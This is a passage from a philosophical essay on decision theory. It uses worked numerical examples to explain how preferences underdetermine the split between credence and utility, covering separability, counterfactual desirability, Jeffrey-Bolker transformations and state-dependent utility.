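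A more natural explanation is that a second good matters less to Ana once she has the first. It also seems odd to say that she dislikes having both. Suppose freedom from pain gives her 9 units of some good and admiration gives her 11, so both together give her 20. If totals of 0, 9, 11 and 20 have utilities of −5, 0, 1 and 5, the amounts of good add exactly, but each further unit raises her utility by less.

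The interaction affects how Ana chooses between gambles. Suppose one coin toss gives either both goods or neither, and another gives either freedom from pain alone or admiration alone. Both offer an even chance of each good. Carl would be indifferent, because both gambles are worth 0.5 to him. For Ana the first is worth 0 and the second 0.5, so she prefers the second, which guarantees her one of the goods. Her choices fit either description, so we could call this a fact about how her goods combine or a dislike of risk.

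In *Intrinsic Utility's Compositionality*, Weirich (2015) argues that the intrinsic utility of a world depends on the intrinsic utilities of its parts. He divides the world that an option would produce into the option's consequences and other events. His argument relies on the norm that an ideal agent who is intrinsically indifferent between the consequences of two options should also be intrinsically indifferent between the worlds they would produce.

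Whether Ana's case violates the norm depends on what counts as a consequence. Suppose a concert would add 4.5 to her utility whether or not people admired her, and that, considering only the experiences themselves, she is indifferent between going to the concert and being free of pain. Relief from pain adds only 4 if people already admire her, so she prefers the world with the concert, but it adds 5 if they don't, in which case she prefers the world with relief. A defender of the norm could reply that taking a painkiller has the further consequence that she is both free of pain and admired. The norm would then hold, but the consequences would be much closer to complete outcomes than to the single features Ana would name.

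### Which features?

So far we have assumed that Ana cares about pain and admiration, but even this does not follow from the four outcomes. Let "match" be the proposition that people admire her if and only if she is free of pain.

| Free of pain | Admired | Match | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 5 |
| Yes | No | No | 0 |
| No | Yes | No | 1 |
| No | No | Yes | −5 |

Any two of the first three columns determine the other. "Free of pain" and "match" therefore generate the same four outcomes as "free of pain" and "admired". Someone could claim that Ana's basic attitudes concern pain and match, and that she cares about admiration only because of how it combines with them. That claim would fit all her preferences.

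For one agent, freedom from pain adds 10 to the value of an outcome if there is a match and takes away 1 if there isn't. A match adds 5 if she is free of pain and takes away 6 if she is in pain. It is hard to say that she has a basic desire for either feature, since each can make things worse.

Schwarz's chapter turns this reaction into a test. An agent's preferences are weakly separable if her preference between two outcomes that differ in only one feature never depends on the other features. We would expect someone with a basic desire for happiness, for example, to prefer being happier whenever everything else she cares about stays the same. Schwarz suggests that if an agent's preferences over a list of features are not weakly separable, the list does not represent all her basic desires. For Ana, the pair "free of pain" and "admired" passes this test, but any pair that includes "match"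 fails.

With only two features, though, this is weak evidence. We can divide four outcomes into two equal halves in three ways, and any two of these divisions generate all four outcomes. If the outcomes have four different utilities, exactly one of the three pairs of divisions is weakly separable, namely the pair for which the best and worst outcomes differ in both features. We could assign Ana four different utilities at random, and the test would still find a pair of apparent basic desires.

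The test is harder to pass with more features, especially in its stronger form. Preferences are strongly separable if the ranking of outcomes that differ in one or more features never depends on the features they share. In Schwarz's example, you are looking for a flat and care only about size, location and price. At £500 a month you prefer a central flat of 50 m² to a beach flat of 40 m², but at £400 you prefer the beach flat. These preferences violate strong separability because your ranking of the two flats depends on the price they share. They do not violate weak separability, since you could still always prefer a larger flat to a smaller one in the same place at the same price.

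Suppose an agent cares about at least three features, and her preferences are complete and transitive. Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, under some technical conditions, we can represent her preferences by adding a number for each feature exactly when her preferences are strongly separable. If the range of possibilities is rich enough, those numbers are unique except for the choice of zero and unit. Debreu's theorem therefore offers a way to measure basic desires without using gambles, but we have to choose the list of features before we can apply it.

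Some sensible preferences aren't separable. Schwarz imagines that you care about how much pleasure you and your three friends have, and that you prefer everyone to have an equal amount. You prefer levels of 2, 2, 2 and 2 to levels of 2, 2, 2 and 8, but you also prefer 8, 8, 8 and 8 to 8, 8, 8 and 2. Giving the last friend more pleasure makes things worse in the first comparison and better in the second. By Schwarz's test, the four levels of pleasure cannot be all of your basic concerns, and the obvious thing to add is equality. But the four levels determine whether there is equality, so we can't vary it while holding them fixed, and the test can't confirm that the longer list is right in this case.

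Simplicity is another possible guide. If an agent cares about ten independent yes-or-no questions, there are 1,024 complete outcomes. If her values add, we can set the outcome in which every answer is no at zero and describe her utilities with just ten weights. This is a good reason to look for features whose values add when an agent is complicated. Ana's description gets no shorter, because a starting point, two weights and an interaction are four numbers, as many as her four utilities. How simple a description seems also depends on its vocabulary. We define "match" using "admired" and "free of pain", but someone who started with "match" could define "admired" as "free of pain if and only if there is a match".

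Perhaps the right features are the ones that provide the agent's own reasons. Franz Dietrich and Christian List developed a theory of this kind in *A Reason-Based Theory of Rational Choice* (2013), in which an agent's preferences depend on which properties of the options motivate her and how she ranks combinations of those properties. If two options have the same motivating properties, she is indifferent between them. If a new property begins to motivate her but neither option has it, her preference between them stays the same. The ranking of combinations need not be additive, so the interaction in Ana's case causes no difficulty.

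In this theory, caring about admiration and caring about a match are different states of mind, even if they lead to the same preferences today. Suppose Ana stops caring about pain. If admiration was her other reason, she will be indifferent between being admired with pain and without it. If her other reason was the match, she will be indifferent between having both goods and neither. We could therefore learn about her reasons by watching her preferences as her motivation changes.

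To do this, we need some way to tell which properties motivate her at a given time. If we infer them only from her preferences, we face the original problem again. We could ask her, but as Schwarz points out in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, people's motives are often not what they believe or say they are. Her answer is still useful evidence, and it favours admiration over the match. But we probably couldn't learn from it whether freedom from pain is worth 4, 4.5 or 5 in itself, and there may be no fact about her that determines this.

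### Caring about what might have been

Some desires concern what would have happened as well as what does happen. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Counterfactual Desirability*, discuss a hospital with one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have equal claims to it. Many people would rather toss a coin than give it to either of them directly, because whoever loses the toss at least had a chance. But if the only possible outcomes are "Ann gets the kidney" and "Bob gets the kidney", the value of the coin toss is an average of their values, so the toss cannot be better than both.

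They explain the Allais paradox, a puzzle about choice, in a similar way. Someone draws one of a hundred tickets at random, and you choose between the lotteries L1 and L2, then separately between L3 and L4.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | £0 | £2,500 | £2,400 |
| L2 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £2,400 |
| L3 | £0 | £2,500 | £0 |
| L4 | £2,400 | £2,400 | £0 |

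In repeated experiments, people have tended to prefer L2 to L1 and L3 to L4. No assignment of utilities to the three sums of money can produce both preferences. L1 and L2 give the same prize for tickets 35 to 100, and so do L3 and L4. If we ignore those tickets, the two choices are identical.

Suppose £2,400 has a utility of 100, £2,500 has 104 and £0 has 0. L3 is worth 34.32 and L4 is worth 34, which fits people's preference for L3, but L1 is worth 100.32 and L2 only 100, which conflicts with their preference for L2. Now suppose that winning nothing is worse when you could have had £2,400 for certain, and give that outcome a utility of −50. L1 falls to 99.82, so L2 is better. L3 does not change, because if you win nothing there, you would probably have won nothing with L4 either.

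Some philosophers reject explanations of this kind because they think only what actually happens can matter, a view Bradley and Stefánsson call ethical actualism. Broome, for example, asks how something that never happens could affect the value of something that does. His solution to the paradox is to include regret or unfairness in the description of the outcome. Bradley and Stefánsson accept that outcomes need fuller descriptions, but they want an explanation of what makes an outcome fair or regrettable. Otherwise, one could defend any choice by adding a convenient new property.

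They add counterfactual propositions to Jeffrey's theory. In the simplest version, each basic possibility is a pair of worlds, the actual one and the one that would have been actual if some supposition had been true. In one such possibility, the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, but Ann would have got it on tails. In another, the coin lands heads and Bob gets the kidney, and he would also have got it on tails. If the first is worth 11 and the second 10, and the same is true with Ann and Bob swapped, tossing the coin is worth 11 and giving the kidney directly to either of them is worth 10. These preferences obey Jeffrey's averaging axiom.

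The utilities of these pairs do not depend on credence, so they can still be fundamental values. But they are harder to derive from separate desires about what happens, because the value of Bob's getting the kidney depends partly on what would have happened to Ann. If there is a basic desire here, it is for a relation between actual and merely possible events.

Bradley and Stefánsson also prove that if the desirabilities of what would happen under incompatible suppositions add, the agent must treat those counterfactuals as probabilistically independent. This is often unreasonable. If you know that exactly one of two boxes contains a prize, learning that you would win by opening one tells you that you would lose by opening the other. An assumption that seems to be only about value thus limits what the agent can believe. Since desirabilities already depend on the agent's beliefs, we have to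 look for additive basic values in the utilities instead.

### Valuing the chances themselves

Someone can also care about how likely an outcome was. Winning against the odds may be more satisfying than winning as the favourite. *The intrinsic value of risky prospects*, a 2020 paper in the journal *Synthese*, divides the value of a prospect into an instrumental part and an intrinsic part. A prospect L gives each possible outcome Aᵢ a chance xᵢ. With Des(T) set to zero:

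Des(L) = Σ xᵢ × Des(Aᵢ) + Σ xᵢ × Des(L | Aᵢ)

The first sum is the instrumental value of L, which comes only from the outcomes L might lead to, and the second is its intrinsic value, which comes only from the chances L gives those outcomes. Des(L | Aᵢ) is Bradley's conditional desirability, so it measures how much better or worse it is, given the outcome Aᵢ, to reach it through L.

The formula follows from Jeffrey's axiom and the Principal Principle, which requires an agent's credence in an outcome to be x given that its objective chance is x. Des(L) is an average of the values of reaching each outcome through L, by Jeffrey's axiom, and the Principal Principle makes the chances the weights. Splitting each of those values into the value of the outcome and the value added by L gives the two sums.

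One of the paper's characters, Ruth, values winning against the odds. To see how the formula works, suppose she will face either long odds, with a 20 per cent chance of winning, or short odds, with an 80 per cent chance. Winning has a utility of 12 at long odds and 10 at short odds, and losing has a utility of 0 either way. If she thinks the two prospects equally likely, Des(win) is 10.4, because most of the ways she could win involve short odds. The long odds have a desirability of 0.2 × 12 = 2.4. Their instrumental value is 0.2 × 10.4 = 2.08, leaving an intrinsic value of 0.32. (Ruth's utilities are on a fixed scale here, which doesn't affect the intrinsic part.)

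| Credence in long odds | Des(win) | Intrinsic value of long odds | Intrinsic value of short odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.4 | 0.32 | −0.32 |
| 0.8 | 11 | 0.20 | −0.80 |

If Ruth becomes more confident that she will face long odds, their intrinsic value falls from 0.32 to 0.20, even though her utilities stay the same. A win at long odds is now closer to what she expects from a win in general, so the long odds add less to it. Intrinsic value in this paper's sense therefore depends on credence, which makes it a derived value. Ruth's fundamental values are the utilities of winning at long odds, winning at short odds, and losing.

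The table also illustrates that if an agent is certain to face exactly one of several prospects that differ in the chances they give, the prospects' intrinsic values, weighted by her credences, always sum to zero. In the first row the two values cancel, and in the second, 0.8 × 0.20 + 0.2 × (−0.80) = 0. So Ruth cannot find every prospect she might face intrinsically good. This would be a strange restriction on basic desires, but it makes sense if the intrinsic value of a prospect measures how it compares with the others she might have faced.

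The chances in this theory are objective, so a desire about them is still a desire about how the world is. Someone might instead care about how risky an option is by her own credences. Bradley and Stefánsson mention Weirich's 1986 proposal to count an option's risk among its consequences. If we measure that risk by the agent's credences, her beliefs become part of the outcome. We can still give each such outcome a fixed utility, because what she believes is a fact about the world. But when her beliefs change, so do the outcomes open to her. Two people with the same utilities could then face the same lottery but have different outcomes open to them, because one is more confident of winning.

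## One set of preferences, many divisions into belief and value

So far we have worked out Ana's preferences from her credences and utilities. An observer would have to infer her credences and utilities from her preferences. If different combinations of credences and utilities led to the same preferences, the observer could not tell from those preferences which of her desires come from her values and which from her beliefs.

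### Two billionaires

*Utility functions and probabilities are entangled*, a short online post, describes two billionaires, April and Autumn, who give to a malaria charity. Both think that research on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend, has a 0.001 per cent chance of working, and that success would be as good as saving 10 billion lives. The research therefore has an expected value of 100,000 lives, less than the malaria charity offers. April then comes to believe that the research has a 10 per cent chance of working. Autumn still thinks the chance is 0.001 per cent, but moral arguments about the distant future convince her that success would be as good as saving 100 trillion lives. Each now puts the expected value of the research at a billion lives, so both fund it, April because she changed a belief and Autumn because she changed a value.

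Other choices could still distinguish the two women. Suppose a donor offers to buy mosquito nets that would save 1,000 lives, but only if the research works. If both women value those lives equally whether or not the research works, the offer is worth 100 lives to April and 0.01 to Autumn. So the example shows that one decision is not enough to separate belief from value, but an observer who knew all of their preferences might be able to.

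### Bolker's transformation

In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, even a complete ranking of propositions is usually not enough. Bolker (1967), in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*, gave a theorem about how far such a ranking determines an agent's credences and desirabilities. Take any agent with credences P and desirabilities Des, choose four numbers a, b, c and d, and define a second pair:

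Des₂(A) = (a × Des(A) + b) / (c × Des(A) + d)

P₂(A) = P(A) × (c × Des(A) + d)

The second pair ranks all propositions exactly as the first does if the four numbers meet three conditions, which Broome sets out:

- ad − bc is above zero, which keeps the ranking from reversing.
- c × Des(A) + d is above zero for every A, which keeps credences positive.
- c × Des(T) + d equals 1, which gives the tautology a credence of 1.

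This is a Jeffrey-Bolker transformation. Bolker's theorem also rules out any other alternatives when the algebra is atomless and complete. A complete algebra contains the disjunction of any set of its members, however large.

Suppose Dana has the credences and utilities that result from applying the transformation to Ana's with a = 1, b = 0, c = 0.1 and d = 0.94. For pain, c × Des + d is 0.1 × (−3) + 0.94 = 0.64. Dana's credence that she will be in pain is therefore 0.3 × 0.64 = 0.192, and pain's desirability for her is −3/0.64, or about −4.69.

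| Proposition | Ana's credence | Dana's credence | Des for Ana | Des for Dana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free of pain and admired | 0.3 | 0.432 | 5 | 3.47 |
| Admired | 0.4 | 0.536 | 4 | 2.99 |
| Free of pain | 0.7 | 0.808 | 2.14 | 1.86 |
| In pain and admired | 0.1 | 0.104 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Tautology | 1 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Free of pain and not admired | 0.4 | 0.376 | 0 | 0 |
| Not admired | 0.6 | 0.464 | −1.67 | −2.16 |
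| In pain | 0.3 | 0.192 | −3 | −4.69 |
| In pain and not admired | 0.2 | 0.088 | −5 | −11.36 |

Dana thinks pain is less likely than Ana does, but she minds it more. Both rank the propositions in the same order, including the six not in the table.

To see why, compare any two propositions A and B. Subtracting one fraction from the other gives:

Des₂(A) − Des₂(B) = (ad − bc) × (Des(A) − Des(B)) / ((c × Des(A) + d) × (c × Des(B) + d))

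Everything on the right except Des(A) − Des(B) is positive, so the two differences always have the same sign. Dana's desirabilities also obey Jeffrey's averaging axiom. Her credences equal cQ + dP, and her credences times her desirabilities equal aQ + bP, where P is Ana's credence and Q is P times Ana's desirability. P and Q both add up over incompatible propositions, so these combinations do too.

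If c is zero, d must be 1, and the transformation changes only the zero and unit of utility. If c is positive, credence rises for propositions that are better than the agent's overall expectation and falls for worse ones. To compensate, the utilities of good outcomes move closer together and those of bad outcomes move further apart. For Ana, c can be anything between about −0.227 and 0.179, because outside that range some outcome would have a credence of zero or less. Her credence that she will be in pain could therefore be anything between about 0.11 and 0.55.

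The heir who thought all shares of the estate equally likely, with a utility of 2x for a share x, has an atomless algebra, so Bolker's full theorem applies. Setting a = 1, b = 0 and c = d = 0.5 turns her into a second heir, who expects a larger share, with a probability density of x + 0.5 and a utility of 2x/(x + 0.5). Half the estate is worth 1 to the second heir and all of it only 1.33, so each further part matters less to her than the one before. The two heirs have identical preferences, although the first is neutral about the size of her share and the second is optimistic but has diminishing returns.

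### What the preferences do settle

Every Jeffrey-Bolker transformation preserves some facts about Ana's values. Des₂ depends only on Des, so outcomes that are equally good for Ana are equally good for Dana. Ana and Dana therefore have the same complete outcomes and rank them in the same order. We can identify what has fundamental value for Ana from her preferences, but not how far apart the outcomes are in value. For Ana, being free of pain and unadmired is 5 better than the worst outcome and 5 worse than the best. For Dana, the gaps are 11.36 and 3.47.

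This freedom also affects whether Ana's values for single features can simply be added together. Freedom from pain was worth 5 to her without admiration and 4 with it, so the two goods seemed to interact. But if we set a = 1, b = 0, c = −0.0205 and d = 1.0123 (rounded), the utilities of her four outcomes become 1.01, 5.49, −4.49 and 0, in the order of the original table. Freedom from pain is now worth 4.49 with or without admiration, and admiration is worth 5.49 with or without pain. Her credence that she will be in pain rises only from 0.3 to 0.322. Someone who knew only her ranking of propositions could not tell whether her goods interact or simply add, as Carl's do.

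### Evidence does not separate them

Ana and Dana still have the same preferences after both learn E, even though they started with different credences. Ana now ranks each proposition A by Des(A and E), and Dana ranks it by Des₂(A and E). The transformation preserved every comparison between propositions, including the one between "A and E" and "B and E", so Ana and Dana rank A and B the same way.

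Their new credences and desirabilities are also related by a transformation of the same form. We get it by dividing a, b, c and d by P₂(E)/P(E), which makes Dana's credences add up to 1 again. For example, suppose both learn that people will admire them if and only if they are in pain. Ana had a credence of 0.5 in this and Dana had 0.48, so we divide by 0.96. Dana then assigns a desirability of 0.96 to being in pain and 0 to being free of pain, so her desire reverses just as Ana's did.

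They also still agree after weaker evidence if they assign it the same likelihoods. If a rumour is four times as likely when E is true as when it is false, Ana's credence in E rises from 0.5 to 0.8 and Dana's from 0.48 to about 0.79. If the rumour instead gave them both the same new credence, their preferences could differ. At a credence of 0.93 in E, for example, Ana would still want to be free of pain, but Dana would want to be in pain.

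A founder thinks her startup has a 10 per cent chance of making $9 billion, but would feel more comfortable believing that it had a 90 per cent chance of making $1 billion. Her expected profit is $0.9 billion either way. An objection in the comments on *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* is that if she switched to the second belief, she could no longer use evidence properly. Evidence that favours success by two to one should raise a credence of 10 per cent to about 18 per cent, and her expected profit to $1.64 billion. If she starts from 90 per cent, the same evidence raises her credence to about 95 per cent, and her expected profit to only $0.95 billion. To expect $1.64 billion from a $1 billion payoff, she would need a credence of 164 per cent.

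However, the two profits are on different scales. Moving from 10 per cent and $9 billion to 90 per cent and $1 billion is a Jeffrey-Bolker transformation that turns any value x, in billions, into 81x/(80x + 9). It takes 1.64 to 0.95, which is what the founder gets by updating. Whether she decides correctly depends on how she values her alternatives. Suppose someone offers her $1.2 billion for the company.

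| | Original values | Only the startup rescaled | Everything rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping the startup, before the evidence | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Keeping the startup, after the evidence | 1.64 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Selling for $1.2 billion | 1.20 | 1.20 | 0.93 |

On the original values, she should sell if she doesn't have the evidence and keep the company if she does. If she rescales only the startup, she will sell either way, so the objection holds. If she rescales everything, her decisions are correct and the objection fails. But she then has to regard $1.2 billion for certain as nearly as good as $9 billion, which has a value of 1 on the new scale. She also has to change her credence about what she will do. If she thought keeping and selling equally likely before the evidence, her credence that she will keep the company falls to about 44 per cent.

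Another reader replied that the founder's two bets are not equally good, because money hardly matters after the first $10 million or so. This is a good reason not to measure her utility in dollars, but it doesn't affect the point about evidence. A more practical worry in the same discussion is that someone with a limited picture of the world can't change one probability without changing others. Most people couldn't keep track of all the changes needed to rescale everything correctly.

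### Nesov, Wei Dai and Demski

Wei Dai (2009) discusses the same freedom in a LessWrong post, *Why the beliefs/values dichotomy?*, and credits Vladimir Nesov with observing that two probability functions can replace a probability function and a utility function. For Ana, adding 6 to each utility makes them all positive, and dividing the results by 6.6 makes her overall expectation 1. Multiplying these rescaled utilities by her credences gives the second probability function, with values 0.106, 0.5, 0.030 and 0.364, which add up to 1. The desirability of a proposition is then its second probability divided by its first, which for pain is 0.136/0.3, or about 0.45. Because both functions are probability functions, one can mix them in various proportions without changing any preference, and it is no longer obvious which of them represents belief.

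Wei Dai wanted to know why people have the particular division between belief and value that they do. He thought this mattered because people treat beliefs as more objective than values. His example was Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for an AI that would work out what an idealised humanity would want. The AI would correct people's mistaken beliefs but treat their values with much more respect.

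Ana and Dana, who start with the same preferences, show why the division matters for such a proposal. Suppose someone convinces Dana that Ana's credences are right, while Dana's utilities stay the same. Dana's overall expectation drops from 0.6 to about −1.13, because she now gives more credence to the outcome she dreads. Being free of pain and unadmired still has a utility of 0 for her, so it would now be good news. It would still be bad news for Ana, whose overall expectation is still 0.6, so the two no longer have the same preferences.

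Demski later developed a geometric version of the idea, which he credits to Scott Garrabrant. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with its credence as the horizontal coordinate and its credence times its desirability as the vertical one. The arrow's slope is therefore the proposition's desirability, and the agent prefers propositions whose arrows have greater slopes. When A and B are incompatible, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". For Ana, pain is the arrow (0.3, −0.9) and freedom from pain is (0.7, 1.5), which add up to the tautology's arrow, (1, 0.6).

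A Jeffrey-Bolker transformation stretches, slants or rotates this picture without flipping it over. The arrows keep their order by angle as long as they all stay to the right of the vertical axis. On this view, choosing which direction counts as probability is like choosing which way to draw the axes on a map.

Demski's example is a traveller who can take a left or a right path and doesn't know which of two worlds she is in. In the city world, the left path leads to a golden city and the right one to bandits. In the village world, the left path leads to a swamp and the right one to a pleasant village. She thinks the worlds equally likely and has no idea which path she will take. The table shows the effect of rotating her arrows by 30 degrees and rescaling the credences to add up to 1.

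| | Credence before | Value before | Credence after | Value after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, city world | 0.25 | 1 | 0.106 | 3.73 |
| Left, village world | 0.25 | −0.5 | 0.322 | 0.06 |
| Right, city world | 0.25 | −1 | 0.394 | −0.27 |
| Right, village world | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.178 | 1.51 |
| Left | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.428 | 0.97 |
| Right | 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.572 | 0.29 |

She prefers the left path in both versions. Before the rotation, her credence that she is in the city world is 0.5 given either choice. After the rotation, it is 0.25 given that she goes left and 0.69 given that she goes right, as if her choice were evidence of where the city is.

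A causal decision theorist would not regard the two versions as equivalent, because the transformation preserves rankings by desirability but can change which act is most choiceworthy on the causal theory. Suppose the left path is worth 1 in one world and −1 in the other, and the right path is worth 0 and 0.1. The right path is then better by 0.05 on both the causal and the evidential theory. After the same rotation, the right path still has higher desirability, at 0.65 against 0.58. But if we weight the new values by the new credences in the two worlds, without treating her choice as evidence, the left path is better, at 1.18 against 0.67.

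Demski suggests that the picture makes it more natural to think of probability as a measure of how much an agent cares about what happens in each world. An agent with a prior of 0.01 in some world would then give little weight to how things go there. This fits the prior's role in choice, since a world's probability and utility affect a decision only through their product. It fits less well with the prior's role in describing how strongly the agent expects each world. Someone may care a great deal about a disaster she is confident will never happen, and she would be surprised if it did.

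### State-dependent utility

Savage's theory derives a single probability function from an agent's preferences between acts, which seems to avoid the problem, but it assumes that a consequence has the same utility in every state. In 1990, Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane examined what happens without this assumption. If we multiply the probability of each state by some positive number and divide the utility of every consequence in that state by the same number, the expected utility of every act stays the same.

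In the omelette example, suppose John's credence that the sixth egg is good is 0.9 and his utilities are those in the table. Another man, Jack, thinks the egg is equally likely to be good or rotten. His utility for each consequence is 1.8 times John's if the egg is good and 0.2 times John's if it is rotten.

| Act | John: egg good | John: egg rotten | Jack: egg good | Jack: egg rotten | Expected utility for both |
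|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Break it into the bowl | 10 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 9.0 |
| Break it into a saucer | 9 | 7 | 16.2 | 1.4 | 8.8 |
| Throw it away | 7 | 8 | 12.6 | 1.6 | 7.1 |

John and Jack will both break the egg into the bowl, and they would agree about any other act with consequences of this kind. Savage compares probabilities by asking which event an agent would rather stake a prize on, and he takes that event to be the more probable. Jack would rather win the prize if the egg is good, but only because the prize would be worth more to him then. Savage's method would therefore miss the difference between the two men and assign Jack John's credence of 0.9.

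This exchange is familiar in finance. *Utility functions and probabilities are entangled* also describes an investor called Bart, who prefers bonds to shares. He may need the money for his retirement, or he may have grown up during a financial crash and overestimate the risk of another. Professional traders often calculate as if losses were more likely than they believe, because it simplifies the mathematics. Suppose a trader thinks a crash has a probability of 0.1, and a dollar would be worth three times as much to her after a crash. She can calculate as if the crash had a probability of 0.25 and a dollar were worth the same either way, because 0.1 × 3 and 0.9 × 1 are in the same ratio as 0.25 and 0.75.

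The method allows far more divisions into belief and value than Bolker's transformation does. Jack's credence could have been any number between 0 and 1, given suitable utilities. The method also changes what counts as a complete outcome. A five-egg omelette has a single utility for John, but its utility for Jack depends on the state, so a complete outcome for Jack must include both the omelette and the state.

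The same exchange doesn't work for Ana in Jeffrey's theory. Suppose we give each of her four outcomes a credence of 0.25 and adjust its utility to keep the product of credence and utility the same. Being in pain and admired then has a desirability of 0.4, which is below her overall expectation of 0.6, whereas before the change it was above her overall expectation. The exchange works in Savage's theory because every act covers all the states, so the total probability is always 1. In Jeffrey's theory, a proposition is true in only some worlds, so we have to divide by its credence to find its desirability, and the exchange has changed that credence.

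Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, argues that state-independent utility is a tacit convention that Savage's axioms do not imply. The probabilities Savage derives may therefore not represent the beliefs of an agent who satisfies every axiom. *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* adds that infinitely many priors fit the same preferences, so one cannot test whether Savage's probabilities are the agent's actual beliefs, even if the agent has beliefs that a probability function could measure.

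### Fixing the division with more preferences

In the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, some agents' preferences fit only one set of credences. Broome explains that this happens when utility has neither an upper nor a lower limit. A transformation has to keep c × Des(A) + d above zero for every proposition A. If Des(A) has no upper limit, c can't be negative, and if it has no lower limit, c can't be positive. So c must be zero, and the transformation leaves the credences unchanged.

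Ana has a best and a worst outcome, so this doesn't apply to her, but her credences could vary less if her utilities covered a wider range. Suppose she also gave tiny credences to outcomes worth 1,000 and −1,000, too small to affect her other figures noticeably. Then c would have to be between about −0.001 and 0.001, and her credence that she will be in pain between about 0.299 and 0.301.

Many decision theories prohibit unlimited utilities because of the St Petersburg gamble, which offers a utility of 2 with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. Each prize adds 1 to the expected utility, which is therefore infinite. In Jeffrey's theory, one can't assign whatever probabilities one likes to outcomes, so unlimited utilities don't cause this problem. It is harder to say which preferences have unlimited utilities. Broome notes that an agent with unlimited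 utilities cannot have a best or worst prospect, but some agents with limited utilities don't have one either. Jeffrey gave an exact condition, which Broome finds hard to grasp intuitively.

Another way to fix credences is to ask about gambles with known chances. Suppose a fair coin will give Ana her best outcome on heads and her worst on tails. The gamble is worth 0 to her, the same as being free of pain and unadmired, so she is indifferent between the two. If Dana also thinks the coin is fair, the gamble is worth about −3.95 to her, and she would rather not take it. Dana could share Ana's indifference only by believing that heads had a 77 per cent chance. If someone swapped the prizes, she would have to believe that tails had the 77 per cent chance instead. So someone with Dana's credences and utilities can't have Ana's preferences if they think a coin's chances don't depend on the prizes.

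A theory of this kind needs preferences about gambles that may be impossible. For example, it might require an agent to imagine that a coin toss determines tomorrow's weather. Jeffrey thought the main advantage of his own theory was that agents could keep their actual beliefs about what causes what. In *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, Joyce raises a similar problem for a theory by Peter Fishburn, which needs acts that can make up for anything. Performing such an act could leave you indifferent between an asteroid destroying all life and a thousand years of peace, and Joyce thinks no such act exists.

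In Savage's theory, one could stipulate that utilities do not depend on states. This is more reasonable when the description of a consequence includes everything the agent cares about, such as whether guests are coming to eat the omelette. But the stipulation gives Jack the wrong credence, because he cares less about breakfast if the egg is rotten. It would help to ask John and Jack what they would do if they knew the egg was equally likely to be good or rotten. John would use the saucer, because it would be worth 8 to him and the bowl only 5. Jack already thinks the two equally likely, so he would still use the bowl. These answers go beyond their actual choices, and we have to trust that the men can imagine having different beliefs while keeping their values the same.

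### Convenience

Wei Dai suggested in the comments on his post that a probability function and a utility function might be easier to work with than two probability functions. An agent with two probability functions has to update both whenever it learns something, but it can leave a utility function unchanged. This is a good reason to store values as utilities, but it doesn't favour one set of utilities over another. Dana's utilities for the four outcomes stay fixed when she learns something, just as Ana's do.

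He also suggested that evolution might have favoured a division that makes communication easier. If two people have the same prior, one can tell the other her conclusion, and the other can adopt it without going through the evidence. It would therefore help if people shared a prior as far as possible and differed mainly in their utilities. In Savage's setting, we can always describe two people as sharing a prior if they agree about which states are possible, because state-dependent utilities can compensate for any difference in their credences. Jeffrey's theory gives less freedom. No Jeffrey-Bolker transformation turns Beth's credences into Ana's, because the ratio between their credences in an outcome would have to be a linear function of its utility, and it isn't.

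Broome found that this limit affects how different people's preferences combine. In 1955, the economist John Harsanyi proved that if society's preferences are coherent and respect everything its members agree on, one can treat social utility as the sum of individual utilities. Broome showed that in the Jeffrey-Bolker theory, this works only if transformations can bring everyone's credences into agreement. Ana and Beth don't meet this condition, but Ana and Dana do, even though they seem to disagree about how likely pain is.

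### Belief beyond preference

The replies so far try to find the division between belief and value in preferences. Joyce thinks it is a mistake to derive the laws of rational belief from those of rational desire. His theorem in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* starts from two rankings, one of what the agent prefers and one of what she finds more likely, each under various suppositions. If the rankings satisfy his axioms, they determine a unique set of credences and fix utilities up to the choice of zero and unit.

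A ranking of propositions by likelihood would help distinguish Ana from Dana. Ana thinks that being free of pain and unadmired is more likely than being free of pain and admired, with credences of 0.4 and 0.3. Dana thinks the reverse, with credences of 0.376 and 0.432. A single judgment of likelihood can even rule out every alternative that Bolker's transformation allows. Ana has a credence of 0.3 both in being in pain and in being free of pain and admired. Because these two propositions aren't equally desirable, the transformation multiplies their credences by different amounts unless c is zero. So if we know that she thinks them equally likely, c must be zero.

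Someone who thinks beliefs are just patterns in preference will ask where this extra ranking comes from. Meacham and Weisberg argue in *Rejecting Representationalism* that belief also affects and responds to emotion, perception and memory, so it would be arbitrary to let preference alone determine what someone believes. For instance, Dana should be more surprised than Ana to find herself in pain, even though they would make the same choices beforehand.

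Belief also has its own role in predicting what will happen. Suppose Ana keeps a record over many days, and her four outcomes occur at rates that match her credences. She can get her credences by counting days. To get Dana's credences from the same record, she would have to count each day of pain without admiration as 0.44 of a day, and each day of admiration without pain as 1.44 days. She could do this only if she already knew how good each outcome was. A commenter on the startup example makes a similar practical point, that nobody knows a better way to learn the right combination of probability and utility than to get each right separately.

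Meacham and Weisberg also question whether the functions in these theorems describe real people. If Sherlock Holmes took on Moriarty's beliefs and values but somehow kept his own preferences, the theorems would still assign him his old credences and utilities. Ordinary people also don't reliably maximise expected utility. Many would drive across town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. One could invent utilities that fit this behaviour, but utility would then cover everything besides belief that shapes preference, including habits and biases that get in the way of what people want.

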